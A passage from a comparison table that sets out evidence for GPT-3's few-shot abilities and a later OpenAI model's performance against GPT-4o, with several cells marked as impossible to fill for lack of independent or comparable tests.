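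| Equal preparation | Larger versions gained more from the same number of examples. Against fine-tuned rivals: cannot be filled, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned GPT-3 | Beat GPT-4o, which also had no reasoning training, but their other training differed. With reasoning training: cannot be filled |
| Tasks chosen beforehand | Success at recovering words with extra symbols between the letters rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with a hundred, but OpenAI devised the test. Independent private tests: cannot be filled | On METR's tasks, an earlier version came between GPT-4o and o1. Rapid learning: no result in OpenAI's announcement |
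| Open-ended use | Readers told its short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time. Expert trials and adoption: cannot be filled | OpenAI's testers preferred it to GPT-4o 57–63% of the time. Adoption: cannot be filled |
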